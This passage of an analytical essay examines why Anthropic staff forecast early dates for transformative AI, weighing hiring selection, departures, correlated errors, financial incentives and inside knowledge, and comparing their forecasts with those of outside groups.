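
The same is true of Anthropic's ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can, and many of whom see advanced AI as a grave danger. Karnofsky and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith both worked at Open Philanthropy, which has close links to the movement, before they joined Anthropic. When Karnofsky left to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, Open Philanthropy announced that he would continue studying which AI capabilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, as he had for about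 a year. So he was convinced that AI could be extremely dangerous before he joined Anthropic, but that belief doesn't imply any particular date for transformative AI.

Many other recruits come from rival companies. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Zeki Data, a British firm that analyses where technical staff work, found more recently that a quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reported that DeepMind staff attributed the departures partly to low morale and partly to the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. People who join for the shares may have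 no strong view about timelines, which would weaken the influence of those who join for the mission on the views heard from Anthropic.

Recent recruits matter a great deal because Anthropic has grown so fast. Zeki puts the annual growth of its research and engineering staff at 152%. At that rate, even if nobody left, about 60% of them would have joined within the past year (1.52 divided by 2.52). The founders' views are by far the best known, but they could be quite different from the typical researcher's.

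### Who leaves

Departures have probably had less effect than hiring. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire found that 80% of employees Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The figure was 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta.

In the group of recruits where 43% have early timelines, the departure of a fifth of the group could raise that share to at most 54% (0.43 / 0.8), which would happen if everyone who left had a later timeline. If people with later timelines were only twice as likely to leave as the others, the share would rise to 47%.

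Other counts of Anthropic's hires and departures vary widely. Zeki found that Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers in 2025 for each one who left. An earlier SignalFire figure, relayed by OODA Loop, was 2.68 engineers hired for each one lost. The two firms count different jobs, but both found far more arrivals than departures. None of these numbers shows why anybody left or when they expected transformative AI.

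The best-known departure doesn't fit the theory that people with late timelines leave. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought both companies were racing towards superintelligence irresponsibly. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He told The Wall Street Journal that in the most extreme scenarios, people could lose control by the end of 2027 (Infostart, *„Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői”*, 2026). He told WIRED that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, 2026).

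When Coxon resigned, Anthropic lost someone who took early dates very seriously. If the most alarmed people tend to leave, departures would make the remaining staff's timelines later on average. But one resignation can't establish a pattern, and Coxon had been there for only four months.

His move to Anthropic does fit the idea that it attracts worried people. He left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's focus on safety, according to Mediafax's *„Ne-ar putea elimina pe toți până la sfârșitul deceniului”*. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what AI could mean for civilisation, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well and were racing anyway. This is one man's impression, but few people have worked at both companies.

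Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That estimate is compatible with many different timelines, because it also depends on how likely he thinks AI able to kill everyone would be to do so. If he thinks the likelihood is one in five, he must give such AI more than a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, but if he thinks it is one in two, that chance need only be above 20%.

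Hubinger also said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was "happening faster than we thought", according to Caras y Caretas' *Investigador de Anthropic renunció porque la IA “podría matarnos a todos”* (translated back from Spanish). This remark is more informative about timelines than his 10% figure, because it suggests that he and some colleagues had expected slower progress.

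### Colleagues who make the same mistakes

People at Anthropic read the same internal documents, use the same models and have lunch together, so if one of them is wrong, the others are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Agreement among 16 of them on 2028 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had each reached that date independently.

Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

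n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 16 forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.5, that is 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.5) = 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9. Adding more people hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand forecasters are still worth only two. If the correlation were 0.1, the original 16 would be worth more than six.

The 0.5 is an assumption, since nobody has estimated the correlation at Anthropic. The formula also applies to errors rather than opinions. Colleagues may agree because they have all seen the same convincing evidence. Their agreement wouldn't make them wrong, but asking a seventeenth colleague would add very little.

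The founders' errors could easily be correlated. In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei helped write OpenAI's best-known paper on scaling laws, and those laws are also Mann's main reason for finding 2028 plausible. If the laws turn out to be a poor guide to when AI can do a researcher's job, several founders will have made the same mistake. The founders also left OpenAI together (Huamani, 2026), which shows that they trusted each other and had similar ideas about how to develop AI, but not that they agreed on when transformative AI would arrive.

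A small survey at another AI company shows how similar colleagues' forecasts can be. In April 2023 Conjecture (2023), a London AI safety start-up, asked its staff when AGI would arrive, using a definition from Metaculus. All 18 people who answered gave median dates between 2027 and 2035, most often 2030 and 2035. The Metaculus forecast at the time was 2031, and Conjecture thought its staff had probably started from that date and adjusted too little.

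Conjecture's staff may also have been alike before they joined. Either way, their answers are not 18 separate pieces of evidence for the early 2030s.

### Money, reputation and attention

By June 2026 Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). Employees with shares have become richer as investors have come to expect more from AI. Even sincere employees can find it easier to accept an argument that makes their shares look valuable than one that makes them look overpriced. Reputation may have a similar effect, because an engineer who expects AI to stall for 20 years would have to explain to her colleagues why she works there.

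Predicting early dates can also hurt the share price, because anyone who says that AI might soon escape human control gives governments a reason to restrict the company's main product. Staff therefore have a clear financial incentive to expect rapid progress, but a much weaker one to talk about catastrophe.

Coxon's case is a small test of whether money shapes the views of Anthropic's staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he resigned two months short of the six that employees must work before any shares vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he has accused it of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to raise their value. His Anthropic shares probably don't explain his views, since he kept those views after giving up the shares. His case shows little about colleagues who have worked there for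 years and have far more to lose.

Public attention also affects which views are heard. Coxon's post got more than 115 million views in about a day. A researcher who resigned because progress seemed disappointingly slow would probably not have made headlines. Interviewers also prefer founders to ordinary engineers, and Clark's job includes telling the public what AI might soon do. We should therefore expect to hear more early dates than a random sample of staff would give.

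Coxon described a pressure in the opposite direction. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, public statements understate how worried these people are. They may also understate how soon these people expect dangerous AI, though Coxon was describing their fear, not their timelines.

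### What staff know before outsiders do

Anthropic's staff have information that outsiders lack, such as the internal data that Anthropic first published in its June report.

They may also know more about how much training a model on work a computer can check, such as code, improves it at messy work like running a small business. If such training helps a lot, AI could take over whole jobs fairly soon. If it doesn't, AI might become superhuman at programming but stay mediocre at management. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of effective altruism, calls this question one of the main disagreements between people who expect AGI soon and people who don't. Its podcast host, Robert Wiblin, thinks AI companies might know more about it from their own unpublished experiments.

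Still, staff usually see a new model a few months before the public does, so their forecasts should change a few months earlier. That can't by itself explain a 20-year gap between a staff member's forecast and an outside expert's, unless the staff member has learned something that the public won't learn when the model comes out.

Clark also says he based his forecast on public information. If so, what he has seen at work adds little support to it, and outsiders can judge his argument about as well as he can.

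Inside knowledge can also make people overconfident. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement, though this is a second-hand story about one person.

### Forecasts from before and after joining

One way to separate these explanations is to compare people's forecasts from before and after they joined Anthropic. If they already forecast early dates before joining, selection is the likelier explanation. If they moved their dates earlier after joining, they may have learned something or absorbed their colleagues' views. But AI progress may have shifted everyone's forecasts over the same period, so the comparison has to subtract the change among similar people outside the company.

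Suppose a researcher's median forecast for transformative AI moves from 2034 to 2031 during her first year at Anthropic, while her friends elsewhere move theirs from 2036 to 2035. Progress that everybody could see accounts for about one year of her three-year shift, and her colleagues' views or inside information could account for the other two. If she learned something real from unreleased models, her friends should close part of the gap once those models come out, but they would have no reason to if she had only picked up her colleagues' views.

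Carlini's case comes closest to a usable test, because he stated his view both just before he joined and eight months later. His error bars were very wide both times, so neither an expectation of early dates nor his new colleagues seem to have determined his public view. But he gave no probabilities, so a change from, say, 20% to 35% wouldn't show.

In his 2021 essays on the "most important century", Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, which wouldn't have counted as an early timeline. The figures he gave after joining Anthropic have no calendar date, so we can't measure whether his timeline changed. Even if we could, the date he joined would be a poor dividing line, because he was already married to the company's president.

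Carlsmith's case is similar. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, he gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI that plans, acts on its plans and understands its own situation well enough to be dangerous. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. When he announced the move, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, but gave no date. He also thought he was substantially more worried about losing control of AI than the typical person at Anthropic, so recruits from the same movement don't all share the company's prevailing view.

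Karnofsky and Carlsmith both joined Anthropic convinced that the development of AI could be among the most important events in history, but in 2021 neither had published a forecast anywhere near 2028. Their cases are better evidence that Anthropic attracts people who think AI is enormously important than that it attracts people who think transformative AI is close. Their forecasts may have changed a lot between 2021 and 2025, as many people's did after ChatGPT.

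Outsiders have continued to revise their forecasts since then. In January 2026 Wiblin said he would be pretty shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027. By July he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He estimated that his AGI timeline had shortened by about a year in 2026, which he thought was typical of the people he reads. He also quotes Paul Christiano, a government researcher who once worked at OpenAI with several of Anthropic's founders. In March, Christiano wrote that progress was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2021, and that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends".

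An Anthropic employee whose median moved forward by a year in 2026 is therefore not unusual. Outsiders such as Wiblin and Christiano have also moved towards the founders' dates. This is only weak evidence that the founders saw something real first, because Wiblin and Christiano belong to much the same circles as many people at Anthropic.

Anthropic could improve this test by asking all new recruits, before they start work and again a year later, how likely they think transformative AI is by various dates. It could ask the same questions of the roughly one in eight technical candidates who turn down its offers. Both groups have passed the same interviews, so if their answers diverged over the year, the difference would mostly reflect what happens to people inside the company.

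### What other groups expect

Comparing Anthropic's staff with people elsewhere can help show whether money or the company's culture leads staff to predict early dates for transformative AI, but each group defines the term differently.

| Group | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| METR's staff | AI could automate 95% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023 | More than half have a median before the end of 2030 |
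| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers | Probably machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Jurkovic polled METR's staff while he was an intern there. He warned that his method wasn't very robust, but his best guess was that about 80% of them had median forecasts before 2030. METR doesn't sell AI models, so its staff's early dates don't depend on the value of its shares. That weakens the case that money is the main cause of early dates at Anthropic. Selection could still be a cause, since people who expect dangerous AI in 2060 are less likely to take a job measuring it today. METR's staff also see some models and company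 data before the public does.

OpenAI's date is close to Clark's, but it is a target, and companies set ambitious targets to motivate staff and impress investors. OpenAI's employees also have much the same incentives as Anthropic's.

The two later dates come from broader groups who were asked about more demanding milestones. AI Impacts has usually asked about machines that can do every task, including physical work such as plumbing. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes jobs that are mainly physical, but in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) it required AI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every other occupation. If AI fell short in just one of those occupations, that date could come years after AI had taken over AI research.

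The institute's 2050 is also conditional. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, as judged by most of the panel. Combining the two figures gives roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

or a 40% chance by 2050. Without the condition, the median would be later still. The institute's superforecasters gave 2047 on the same condition. So definitions explain some of the gap between these groups and Anthropic, but probably not all of it.

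The institute itself warned in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Outside experts can have biases, just as Anthropic's staff can. A professor risks embarrassment in two years by predicting superintelligence by 2028, but will probably have retired before anyone can check a prediction for 2050.

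This warning is a strong reason not to treat 2050 as the neutral answer, but it doesn't establish 2028 as the right one. Benchmarks mostly cover work that is easy to score, and even an expert who made the large correction from 2050 to 2040 would still have a date 12 years later than Clark's. Some of Anthropic's staff have also been wrong in the other direction, as a few were about Opus 4.6.
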